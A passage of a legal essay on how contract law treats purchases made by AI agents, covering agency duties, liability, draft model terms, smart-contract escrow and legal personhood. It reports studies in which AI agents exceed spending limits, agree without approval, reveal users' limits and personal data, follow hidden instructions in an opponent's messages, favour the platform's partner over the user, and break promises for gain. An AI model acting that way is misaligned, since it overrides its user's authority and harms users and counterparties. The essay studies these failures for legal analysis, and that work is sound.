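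Scholz could reply that the law of agency connects the employee's order to the firm, but nothing similar connects the software's order to it. Gilbert + Tobin describe a simpler connection, which they credit to a scholar named Oliver. Anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is thereby making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program offers. This spares a court from working out what the program believed. It also helps with a puzzle that the law professor Hoffman takes from another scholar, Toomey. One language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies that it has a deal. A reasonable observer would see an agreement but could not tell from the words alone whose agreement it was. Oliver's account addresses this by looking to whoever set up each model to trade.

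To keep black-box contracts from failing, Scholz proposes that courts treat the software as a "constructive agent", applying agency rules to it when deciding whether a contract exists, without making it a legal person. The contract would bind the company if the company had authorised the software's act or later ratified it. Scholz expects companies to rely mostly on ratification, since few can predict everything their software will do. She wants objective evidence that the company knew of the act and chose to be bound. The company could supply this by running a second program that reports on the first, by insuring against unexpected acts by the software, or by having a person approve each deal.

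Her aim is accountability. She notes that US commodities regulators struggle to prove the intent behind illegal trades that algorithms make, while firms treat the profitable trades as their own. But the proposal could reduce accountability for ordinary contracts, because a printing firm that kept no records, bought no insurance and never checked its agent would have the best argument that it had not agreed to anything. An insurance policy is also fairly weak evidence that a firm meant to buy ten deliveries of paper.

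### Defences for malfunction, hijacking and unpredictable operation

A more direct way to help deployers is to attribute all of an agent's actions to them but allow specific defences. UETA's drafters received such a proposal. According to TinyFish, which builds AI agents for use on websites, a working group argued in a 1999 memorandum that an electronic agent's operations should count as its user's acts. The user could still plead the agent's lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking or "unpredictable operation". UETA contains no such list of defences.

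The case for a hijacking defence is the strongest. If a thief breaks into the printer's computers and orders paper, the order is not the printer's, just as a forged signature would not be. The defence is even stronger if the mill's own agent hijacked the printer's agent, for instance by using a prompt injection to make it accept a bad price.

Malfunction is a harder case because neither firm may be at fault when the printer's agent orders 100 deliveries instead of ten. But the printer, unlike the mill, chose the software and could have capped its orders. If the order was so odd that the mill should have noticed the error, the law of mistake already helps the printer, and article 8 of the 2024 Model Law would do much the same. A malfunction defence would therefore matter mainly when the mill had no reason to suspect an error, and in those cases the printer ought to pay.

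A defence of unpredictable operation would be worse, because it would cover nearly everything a language model does. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, answer it well. They argue that AI agents have exceeded their instructions in enough published incidents that deployers know, or ought to know, that it can happen. In negligence, a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the risk its deployer took. Their argument is about negligence, but it is if anything easier to make in contract, where a party at common law is usually liable for breach even without fault.

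The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar position for different reasons in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no intentions in the human sense, so a court that looks for them in the software may end up excusing everyone. They propose that courts treat AI programs as risky agents and hold the people who design, deploy and use them to objective standards. For example, courts might require reasonable care or presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions.

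TinyFish describes this as the strictest position on who bears the risk, since a deployer could not escape a contract by claiming not to know what its agent did. For contracts, this is the objective test again. Ayres and Balkin add more on the developer's side, because a developer has usually promised the counterparty nothing, and a duty of reasonable care does not depend on a promise.

### What the law of agency would add

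DeMott's warning about borrowing pieces of agency law still applies, but centuries of disputes over disloyal and careless human agents make that law a useful guide to what can go wrong when someone buys on another's behalf. Some of its rules determine whether the principal must honour a contract with an outsider. Others set out duties that the agent owes the principal, under which the outsider has no claim.

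The rules on dealings with outsiders begin with the agent's authority. A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told it to do and whatever it reasonably understands the instruction to include. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a principal asks for a document to go by overnight mail and names no courier, so the agent may choose one. If the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to bear the extra $50. Apparent authority can go further, because it depends on how things look to the outsider. A person with the title of vice-president and a company purchase order can probably bind the company even if the board has privately told them to sign nothing.

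Suppose the printer had told its software to buy at most eight deliveries. If a court applied these rules by analogy, the software would have no actual authority to agree to ten. The mill would need to show apparent authority, for instance by proving that the printer had registered the software on the mill's ordering system and paid for similar orders before. Without such conduct, the printer could refuse the contract.

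It would lose that right if it ratified. A principal ratifies by accepting an unauthorised contract afterwards, in words or by conduct such as keeping the goods, and the contract then binds it as if it had given authority from the start. It must know the material facts and accept the whole transaction, so the printer could not keep eight deliveries and disown two. A principal also cannot always wait to see which way the market moves, because under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, ratification comes too late once circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to hold the outsider to the contract.

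These rules give the printer a defence that it lacks under the tool view. They are fair to the mill when the agent is human, because agency law also treats the agent as warranting its own authority. An agent who exceeds that authority must compensate the mill, so the mill doesn't have to check it. Software has no money to pay compensation. If courts gave deployers the defence without holding anyone to the warranty, the mill would lose both its contract and its claim. A legislature could make the deployer give the warranty instead, but the printer would then owe the mill roughly what it would have owed under the contract, so it is hard to see what anyone would gain.

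The duties owed to the principal are more promising. Loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit. Riedl and Desai give an example of a breach, in which an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. Obedience requires the agent to stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions. Candour requires it to deal openly with the principal, for instance by reporting offers accurately.

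All three duties protect the printer. The mill cannot complain that the printer's agent failed to bargain hard enough, and if that agent lies to the mill, the mill's remedy comes from the law of misrepresentation. People easily confuse loyalty to the user with honesty toward the other side because they call agents with either quality "trustworthy", but a very loyal agent might well lie to a seller.

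Even if software cannot owe these duties, the company that supplies it can. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the agent of the employers who used them. This was an early ruling in a discrimination case, so it proves little about AI agents that shop. But the alleged agent was a company, which can consent to a relationship and pay damages, so DeMott's objections to treating software as a legal agent do not apply to it.

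### Loyalty to the platform or to the user

Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a legal scholar, find that their fields agree on more than one might expect. The law recognizes implied authority because no principal can list everything an agent should and should not do. Computer scientists have the same difficulty fully specifying a model's objectives, and they try to solve it by training models to behave as people would want. AI companies have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

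According to Riedl and Desai, this training leaves out loyalty. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within budget and may never hear of the cheaper offer, so the agent seems helpful and harmless. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

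Such disloyalty would also be easy to arrange. A company that offers an AI agent normally adds its own hidden instructions to whatever the user types. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of February 2025, ranked the instructions of the platform and the developer above those of the user. Their proposal to train AI agents to be loyal seems too optimistic where the disloyalty comes from the company's own instructions. A legal duty on the company not to take secret commissions would deal with the problem more directly. Existing law helps a little. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a provider that favours its own goods, or charges sellers to be listed, may break antitrust law. But antitrust law protects competition, and would not necessarily get back the $25 that the user overpaid.

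Riedl and Desai find a second gap because computer scientists usually model only the agent and the person who gives it a goal, while agency law also includes a third party, who needs to know whom it is dealing with. A human agent who conceals the principal is personally liable on the contract, and so has a good reason to name the principal that software lacks. They mention bots that reserve restaurant tables for resale, which can leave the restaurant with an empty table and nobody to charge. Unlike the duty of loyalty, a duty to disclose who is behind an AI agent would protect the counterparty.

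For most online shopping, they think the payment system already does this, since a bank backs the buyer's card. They add that the bank can often reverse a payment if the user believes the AI agent exceeded its authority. This protects the user, but if the shop has already shipped the goods in good faith, a reversal makes it pay for a mistake made by somebody else's software.

### How often AI agents exceed their instructions

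Further duties would matter less if AI agents nearly always followed instructions. Gilbert + Tobin's figure of about 10% for phone purchases over budget probably comes from Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*. They had nine language models negotiate with one another over 50 real products, including phones, cars and houses. They gave the buyer's agent the retail price and told it to reject any deal above its budget. They gave the seller's agent both the retail price and the wholesale cost, and told it not to sell below the wholesale cost.

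In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buying agents completed purchases that their users could not afford, and some selling agents accepted less than the wholesale cost. The models differed widely in how well they bargained, so a single figure for all of them is a poor guide to any one agent. The models are also now old, and the test was demanding. It used five budgets, from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost, and at the lowest budget no price could satisfy both sides, so the only correct result was no sale. Buying agents with large budgets also gave in sooner, although their instructions were always to get the lowest price. This finding may be more lasting, and it shows that an agent can serve its user badly while staying within its authority.

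*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested the duties of agency law directly. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, runs each of 252 situations, such as claiming a refund, disputing a medical bill or selling a bicycle, with seven different tactics by the other side, which gives 1,764 scenarios. The AI agent receives a limit it may never go beyond and a range of offers for which it must first ask its user. It sometimes also holds documents it needs permission to share. In 30% of the situations, the user tightens the limit partway through.

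Every model faces the same opponent, a fixed program. If the agent reveals its limit, the opponent offers exactly that and does not change its offer. Liu counts an episode as a success if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. A simple program with hand-written rules succeeded 92% of the time.

The 17 language models Liu tested managed between 6% and 75%. They agreed to something, or shared a protected document, without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, and revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80%. When the opponent's message contained a hidden instruction, they followed it in 5% to 57% of cases. One model supplied the user's passport number and home address to a supposed compliance check. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach.

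These results probably make the agents that companies use today look worse than they are. Liu tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, with at most 120 billion parameters. He switched off extended reasoning where he could, and his opponent takes more advantage of disclosures than language models usually do. The best commercial systems would presumably do better, but many businesses will choose a cheap model.

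The 48% figure does not justify releasing deployers from their contracts, because most of the failures hurt the user and helped the other side. A seller who learns the buyer's limit and charges exactly that benefits from the deal, and the buyer's complaint is about its own software. Breaches that would bear on the agent's authority, such as agreements beyond the limit or without approval, were much less common.

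Some of those are also easy to prevent. Liu tested a simple code check on one model, and it stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements. It did nothing to prevent disclosures, because it did not examine the messages. The law could reasonably require a company that sells AI agents to guarantee that they will not spend more than the user's stated limit, but nobody could yet honestly guarantee that they will keep information confidential.

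Other excesses are harder to define in advance. TinyFish describes a 2026 study in which researchers asked an AI agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent did so but also agreed to share the user's data for personalised advertising, because it had concluded that this was required. A spending limit would not have prevented the data sharing.

### Dividing the loss between developer and user

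Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, proposes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) to divide liability among designers, deployers and users according to how well each could prevent and remedy the harm. Kolt uses "deployer" to mean a company that offers AI agents to others, so the printer would count as a user. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of dealing with bad human agents, such as monitoring and incentives, will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

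The proposal gives sensible results in simple cases. A user who asks for "some paper" should bear the cost of getting the wrong paper. If the user sets a limit of $500 and the agent spends $600, the developer should pay for failing to build in a check. The developer should probably also bear losses from prompt injection, because it can train the model to resist it, although a user who connects the agent to the company bank account against the developer's advice has a weaker case.

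But the proposal would be a poor rule for the mill, which would have to find out how the printer's agent works before it knew whom to sue for $2,000. It is better for the mill to claim from the printer under the contract, and for the printer then to recover whatever share the developer ought to bear. Kolt's test suits the printer's claim against the developer, because the printer at least knows what instructions it gave and can ask the developer for the records.

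At present the second claim is often weak. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about the fees the customer has paid. Consumer law overrides some of these caps, but a printing firm will usually be bound by the cap it agreed to. Suing in negligence is no easier, because courts in the United States and England are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it will not cover the loss when an AI agent pays too much for paper.

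The deployer rightly pays the counterparty, but then often cannot recover from the company whose software caused the loss. This gap is the best argument for further duties, though insurance could fill some of it. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers would discourage businesses from using AI agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. That warning has less force for contracts, where deployers in common-law systems already face strict liability, but it is a reason to make it easier for deployers to recover from the software company.

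### The European Law Institute's rules and draft terms

The European Law Institute (ELI), a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, has tried to write some of these duties down. In 2025 it adopted *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which legislatures may copy but which have no legal force of their own. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, explain that these rules go well beyond the 2024 Model Law. They cover both the effects of using an assistant to make contracts and the contract under which the consumer obtains the assistant. This approach is sensible because a legislature that deals with both contracts is less likely to hold consumers to their assistants' purchases without considering what the supplier owes them.

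Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms for businesses, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. Their version of 28 May 2026 is a working draft that ELI's governing bodies have not approved. Two firms could put the terms in a framework agreement covering their future dealings, or an online marketplace could impose them on its users.

The draft gives users of AI agents some duties that ordinary attribution does not. The parties can list the systems they allow or set technical requirements, and each then warrants that it is using an eligible system. Each must also ensure that its system's settings match the limits in the contract. The draft sets out several possible consequences for using an ineligible system. Under the strictest, the user is responsible for everything the system does, must compensate the other side for its losses and, if the parties choose, gives up any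 right to object to a surprising result.

For eligible systems, the parties can agree that a user will not bear the effects of an "unexpected outcome". The draft has three possible definitions:

1. an action outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract;
2. an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected; or
3. an action that departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract.

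Suppose the mill and the printer had agreed that neither side's agent may quote a price more than 20% away from the mill's price list. The $200 quote would be an unexpected outcome under the first definition, and the mill could escape it even if the printer neither knew nor should have known that the quote was a mistake, which is not the case under article 8. This is fair enough, because both firms had agreed to the limit. The third definition is riskier for the printer, since the mill may have set limits in its own software that the printer has never seen.

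The draft also offers four versions of what happens next. In the simplest, an unexpected outcome does not bind the user. The second lets the user object promptly, but the user escapes only if the other side agrees, so this is little more than a promise to talk. The third lets a user that gives prompt notice choose whether to keep or reject the unexpected deal, which could be valuable if the price of paper is moving, but it does not specify what happens if the user stays silent. The fourth also depends on prompt notice, and a user that stays silent is bound. This last version seems the best for most businesses, because the counterparty soon learns whether the deal stands.

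Terms like these can help only parties who have agreed to them. A shopper's AI agent and a shop it has never visited will have no framework agreement, though a marketplace could supply one through its own terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner have postponed dealing with consumers, since European law on unfair terms would require changes. The developer is not usually a party, so a firm that relies on the draft would still need a separate agreement with the developer to pass on its losses.

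## The view that code can enforce the duty

Even with a well-drafted framework agreement, an unpaid mill has to pursue a claim, and few firms would go to court over $2,000. Supporters of smart contracts want to make the claim unnecessary. If a program already holds the printer's money and pays the mill when the paper arrives, the mill does not need to trust the printer's AI agent or sue the printer.

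The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed smart contracts in the 1990s and gave the vending machine as a primitive example. It takes the coin and releases the drink, so neither side has to give the other credit. The idea arguably suits AI agents better than people. A person who breaks promises gets a bad reputation, but *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. Its deployer may have a reputation, but a mill that sells to thousands of small buyers won't know much about each of them. Automatic payment also helps sellers deal with buyers in countries whose courts they would rather avoid.

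### Holding the price of the paper in escrow

Escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds money until an agreed event occurs. Lawyers and banks have long provided it for house sales. A smart contract replaces them with a program, usually on a blockchain, which is a record that many computers keep in common so that no single one can alter it. For the paper contract, it could work like this:

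1. The two AI agents agree on the price, address and deadline for a delivery and enter them in the program.
2. The printer's agent deposits $2,000, which it cannot withdraw before the deadline.
3. The mill's agent confirms that the money is there, and the mill sends the paper.
4. The carrier scans the paper at the printer's door. A program on a blockchain has no direct access to the outside world, so a data service known as an oracle passes the scan on to it.
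5. If the scan arrives before the deadline, the program releases the $2,000 to the mill. Otherwise it refunds the printer.

The mill would then have received its last $2,000 when the tenth delivery arrived, whatever the printer's agent did next. The printer would be safer too, because it would get its money back if no paper came.

The printer can't use its money while it is on deposit. A deposit for all ten deliveries would tie up $20,000, so the firms would probably prefer to fund one delivery at a time. But the smaller deposit protects the mill less. It secures payment for paper the mill has sent, but not the printer's promise to buy ten deliveries. If the market price fell to $1,500 after the sixth delivery, the printer's agent could decline to fund the seventh. The mill would still have its paper, but it would lose $500 on each of the four remaining deliveries and would have to claim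 that loss as damages in the ordinary way.

### What a delivery scan leaves out

A scan is good evidence that a label passed a scanner. It is poor evidence that the paper behind the label was dry, or of the right weight. The firms could require an inspector's certificate before the program pays, but then they have to pay the inspector and trust the inspector's judgement. They could instead give the printer's agent three days to object, but an agent that would withhold $2,000 without a reason might also object without one, and somebody would have to decide who was right. (Arbitration can do this, at a price.)

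Other duties are even harder to connect to a payment. The escrow program doesn't refer to the false statement about reserved stock, so it pays the mill in full. Good faith is harder still, because it depends on everything the parties did, and nobody knows how to reduce that to a condition a program can test.

Changed circumstances are also a problem for coded contracts. Suppose a flood closes the only road to the printer on the day of the deadline. Many contracts would give the mill more time, but the program refunds the printer at midnight and the mill isn't paid for its late delivery. A programmer could add an exception for floods and perhaps strikes, but not for every event that might excuse a late delivery. Wyse and colleagues, who favour coded contracts, accept that they may do worse in volatile conditions where nobody can foresee every outcome.

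The mistaken $200 quote shows the same weakness from the mill's side. If the printer's agent deposits $200 and the mill's warehouse sends the paper automatically, the program releases the money and stops. The mill may have a good argument under the law of mistake, but it has to sue, whereas without automation it might have noticed the price and kept the paper. Escrow therefore determines who holds the money during a dispute, but not who should win it. Merchants have long found this useful. Under a letter of credit, for example, a bank pays the seller once it receives the right shipping documents, and complaints about the goods come later.

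### Where the terms of the contract are

If the program and the agents' messages conflict, a court has to decide which of them contains the contract. Article 6(1) of the 2024 Model Law addresses part of this problem by providing that nobody may deny a contract validity solely because its terms are in computer code.

In its guide, UNCITRAL distinguishes code that contains the terms of a contract from code that only carries out terms the parties stated elsewhere. The first paragraph of article 6 does not apply to the second kind. The escrow program is the second kind if the AI agents agreed in English on ten deliveries and then set up the program to handle the money. The promise to pay $2,000 is then in their messages, and a fault in the program would not reduce the amount promised. UNCITRAL is right to be wary of calling such contracts "self-executing", since the word suggests that whatever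 the program does must be what the parties agreed.

The other two paragraphs of article 6 concern information that changes, such as a market price or the location of a lorry. The mill and the printer could validly agree on a price that follows a daily index. An offer also does not lose its effect merely because an agent made it in response to live data. UNCITRAL thought a similar rule for performance unnecessary, so article 6 does not specifically cover a payment that a delivery scan triggers. This gap is unlikely to matter, because article 5 already protects actions that automated systems take in performing a contract.

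Article 6 leaves the interpretation of coded terms to national law. The Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, concluded in *Smart legal contracts* (2021) that existing law could deal with such contracts without a new statute. *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts* (Arya, 2021) describes the three forms that the Commission considered. The parties may write their contract in ordinary language and use code only to perform it, write everything in code, or put some duties in each. Contracts wholly in code raise the most difficulties. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission thought them unlikely, because commercial contracts tend to be too complex and nuanced. That was a reasonable expectation for people in 2021, but AI agents can write code about as readily as English, so such contracts may become more common between them.

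The Commission asks what the code would mean to a "reasonable coder", a person who understands code and knows the background that the parties knew. It rejected the view that code needs no interpretation because its meaning is just what the computer does when it runs.

The difference could decide who keeps the last $2,000. Suppose the two AI agents had written the whole paper contract as a program. The program records that there will be ten deliveries, but a common coding error in its counter stops it after nine payments. If the contract means whatever the computer does, the printer owes nothing more. Under the Commission's approach, the printer is in breach, since a reasonable coder would see that the program was supposed to pay ten times. That answer is clearly better, because no sensible mill would agree to give away a tenth of its paper.

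A judge would need an expert coder to reach that answer. Arya compares this with evidence on a foreign-language contract, where the expert only translates and the judge decides what the words mean. A line-by-line translation of code would be much less helpful, since a judge may not know how the instructions work together. The coder would therefore also explain what the program appeared to tell the computer to do.

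Courts can correct the mistake as well as identify it. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*, the Commission envisages orders requiring the parties to deploy revised code that reverses or overrides the original. This works best while the contract is still being performed, and is harder if the error is discovered only after the program has run. Even if a court cannot reverse a payment on a blockchain, it can order the printer to make another payment, because its orders are addressed to people and firms and do not depend on controlling the program.

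### The DAO and "code is law"

Some supporters of smart contracts did not want courts to do any of this. On their view the code is the whole agreement, and a party that dislikes the result should have read it more carefully. They summed this up as "code is law". (The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had made the phrase famous, but he meant that software regulates behaviour, not that it should replace judges.)

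The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain and raised about $150 million, put this idea to the test in 2016. According to the fund's website, its terms were those in the code, and no description elsewhere could add to them. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the withdrawal code, which sent a member's money before reducing the member's balance. The attacker's program responded to each payment by requesting another, and the fund paid again because the balance had not yet changed. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million.

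An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, argued that the code permitted these withdrawals and that the money was therefore the attacker's. If code is law, that argument seems sound. But most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers rejected it, and in July they adopted a software change that moved the money to a new program, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused the change on principle and kept the old record going, and it survives as Ethereum Classic.

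No court ruled on the attacker's argument, but it would probably fail the Law Commission's test. A reasonable coder would have recognised that the function was meant to pay each member's share only once. The fund's terms made the code supreme, but somebody still had to interpret it. Getting the money back required splitting one of the world's largest blockchains, which nobody will do over a paper mill's $2,000.

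### Whether a program that nobody controls is a contract

The developers of a smart contract can keep the power to change it, which would let them repair a flaw like The DAO's. They can also give up that power permanently, which makes the program immutable. An immutable escrow program would appeal to the mill because neither the printer nor the developer can tamper with the money. In November 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered whether an immutable program is a contract.

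*Van Loon v Department of the Treasury* concerned Tornado Cash, a service that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. The Treasury had imposed sanctions on it because North Korean hackers used it. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the court held that the service's immutable smart contracts were not "property" under the sanctions statute. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that removed anyone's ability to change the code, so nobody owned it or could keep others from using it.

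The Treasury replied that its regulations counted contracts of any kind as property. The judges answered that a contract is an agreement between at least two parties, and that an immutable program has only one, the user. The programs also differed from vending machines, to which the lower court had compared them, because an owner can restock or unplug a vending machine and no one could do either to Tornado Cash. A program that somebody controls might help its operator make a contract with a user, but in the judges' view the program itself would still not be the contract.

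The judges suggested that if the developers had ever made an offer to users, they withdrew it by making the code unchangeable. This is odd, because someone who throws away the key to a full vending machine has not obviously withdrawn the offer to sell the drinks. The better reason is that the developers had never promised users anything. The remarks on contract law also carry limited weight elsewhere, because the court was interpreting a sanctions statute and had already found that the programs were not property.

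The ruling does not threaten the contract for paper, because the mill and the printer are two parties with an agreement and the escrow program is only their means of paying. The judges distinguished state laws that protect contracts performed by software, because those laws seem to concern two willing parties. The mill does face a different risk. If a flaw in an immutable escrow program traps the $2,000, no operator has broken a promise to either firm. The firms could try to sue whoever wrote the code for negligence, but the loss is purely financial, so the claim would probably be as weak as one against an AI agent's developer.

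### AI agents that write their own enforceable contracts

All this assumes that AI agents can write sensible contracts for a program to enforce. Wyse and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with CT-Bench, a board game for two agents on a four-by-four grid. To enter a square, a player pays a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and both have two green chips for the start and finish squares. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who does not scores nothing. On some boards, a player cannot reach the corner without the other's chips. Players may promise to pay for each other's moves, but they may also break those promises.

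The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before play began. In the coded version, a judge model turned the deal into a structured list of squares and payers. Once both agents had confirmed the list, the program made each transfer automatically, and a player who had run out of the promised chips scored zero. In the natural-language version, instead of writing a list, the judge model reread the whole negotiation at each turn, and the transfer went ahead if it decided that the agreement covered the move. Six language models each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards.

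| Type of contract | Both players finish, boards where each needs the other | Both players finish, all boards | Share of the best possible joint score, all boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 61% | 60% | 77% |
| Compiled to code | 79% | 79% | 89% |
| Natural language with a judge | 46% | 57% | 75% |

Surprisingly, natural-language contracts did worse than no contract, and misreading by the judge does not seem to be the reason. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves the judge approved, though this count excludes moves it wrongly refused. They attribute the result to the players, who treated an incomplete agreement as if it were complete. Each player needed two chips from the other, but both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the players still had to trade for the rest. Those with natural-language contracts proposed about half as many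 further trades, and when they turned one down, they nearly always cited the contract.

The comparison is not quite fair, however, because agents with coded contracts got a clean list of terms and had to confirm it, while those using natural language had only a long conversation. Some of the benefit may come from writing the terms down clearly, which does not require code.

Enforcement mattered most when one player was unreliable. In a further test on the boards where each player needed the other, GPT-4.1 played against Qwen-3-30B, a small model that kept only 6 of its 133 promises when nothing forced it to. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points when it moved first and 3.2 when it moved second. Those averages rose to 22.8 and 25.8 with a natural-language contract, and to 54.0 and 48.5 with a coded one. But against Haiku 4.5, which kept every promise, GPT-4.1 scored about 70 without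 a contract and about 60 with a coded one. A seller that knows nothing about its buyer therefore has good reason to insist on escrow, though one with a dependable customer might do better without it.

The experiment also produced unfair contracts that code would enforce. In one version, the players could agree to share the points for finishing. On boards where only one player needed help, 39% of these deals gave points to one side only. In a sample negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, one player wrongly claimed that it could reach the goal alone and demanded an extra green chip for its cooperation. The other accepted this and put the chip in the contract. Even if the claim was a mistake rather than a lie, the law of misrepresentation might let the injured party undo the deal, but the program had no way to do so.

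*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared enforceable contracts with other ways of getting AI agents to cooperate. It used four standard games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone would do better if all cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

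A contract can change that if both players agree that a lone defector must pay the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, less than the 2 points from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2 points, more than the 1 point from also defecting. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better choice in both cases. This is closer to automatic damages than to escrow, because the agent can still defect but has to pay for it.

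Tewolde and colleagues had six models propose such contracts, vote on them, decide whether to accept the winner and then play. On a scale where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% the result if everyone cooperates, the averages were:

- 80% with contracts;
- 70% with mediators, meaning a third party that plays on behalf of whoever delegates to it, by a plan that all can see in advance;
- 59% when the same players met repeatedly;
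- 32% when players changed partners but could see a partner's past behaviour, and 23% when they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved; and
- 7% with none of these.

Contracts may not keep their lead over repetition. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, contracts, mediators and repetition all reached at least 99%. Firms that expect to keep trading might then manage without enforcement. But repetition works only if the players do not know which round is the last, and in the experiment there was always an 80% chance of another round. The printer knew that the tenth delivery was the last under the contract, and it did not pay for that delivery.

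The averages also hide a weakness that matters for sales. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns, much as a mill that delivers on credit relies on the buyer to pay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote contracts that made cooperation a rational choice in this game 83% of the time, but the other models succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time. Both experiments used models well behind today's best, so AI agents can probably write better contracts now. Better models would not solve the problem of verification, though. The games recorded every action correctly, while a paper mill has to rely on a scanner that can make mistakes.

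### Agents that show each other their source code

An AI agent might also commit itself by letting the other side read its program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot, a theoretical program that cooperates only if it can prove from the other program's source code that the other will cooperate with it. A result in logic known as Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots can each find this proof, so both cooperate even if they meet only once. Inspection is much less reliable in practice. No general method can determine how an arbitrary program will behave, and a check that looks for matching code can fail because of a trivial difference in how a program is written. A language model is even harder to inspect, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one can read as instructions. The paper's approach avoids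 this by having language models write their strategies as ordinary code for other language models to read, but such a reading is only approximate and proves nothing. The reader also needs assurance that the code it sees is the code that will run. The mill could reasonably check a short escrow program, but it could not tell from the printer's language model whether the printer will fund the next delivery.

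## The view that an AI agent should owe duties in its own right

Escrow programs and readable source code may make payment more likely, but the printing firm remains the debtor. Some writers would make the AI agent a debtor too, or the only one. The agent would promise to pay the $2,000 in its own name and hold its own money, and the mill could sue it.

To do any of this, the AI agent would need legal personality. The American jurist John Chipman Gray gave the standard definition in 1909: a person in the technical legal sense is "a subject of legal rights and duties". Companies and cities meet this definition although they are not human. Different persons can have different rights and duties (a company can own land but cannot marry), so a legislature could make an AI agent a person only for the purpose of buying paper.

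### Solum's artificial trustee

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), in which Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another's benefit. Because a trustee must use reasonable care and make good any loss caused by failing to, the example raises many of the same problems as a contract.

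Solum imagined software gradually taking over the job of trustee. At first it helps a human trustee invest and make payments. Later it invests better than the human, and people who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow its advice. Eventually somebody names the program as trustee, to save the human's fee and avoid the risk of embezzlement.

One objection is that a program with no assets could not compensate anyone for a breach. Solum answered that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee. Insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program, but he thought there was nothing to deter if the program was incapable of stealing. That assumption was reasonable for the simple system he had in mind, and he accepted that a more intelligent one might commit crimes on its own initiative. It would be a poor assumption about today's AI agents,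 which have broken contracts for profit in experiments.

Another objection is that trustees need judgment. Solum borrowed the example of a trust whose terms require it to invest in Imperial Russian bonds, which a revolution then makes worthless. A program that only followed its instructions would keep buying them. He concluded that a program would have to cope with such surprises to be a trustee at all, because the law has no separate category of trustee for simple trusts. He was open to creating such a category if a human could take over in an emergency, and he denied that the human on standby would be the "real" trustee.

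A current language model would probably notice the Russian revolution, which weakens the objection about judgment. The objection that an AI could not pay compensation is now the stronger of the two, because a model still has no money.

### Full and partial legal capacity

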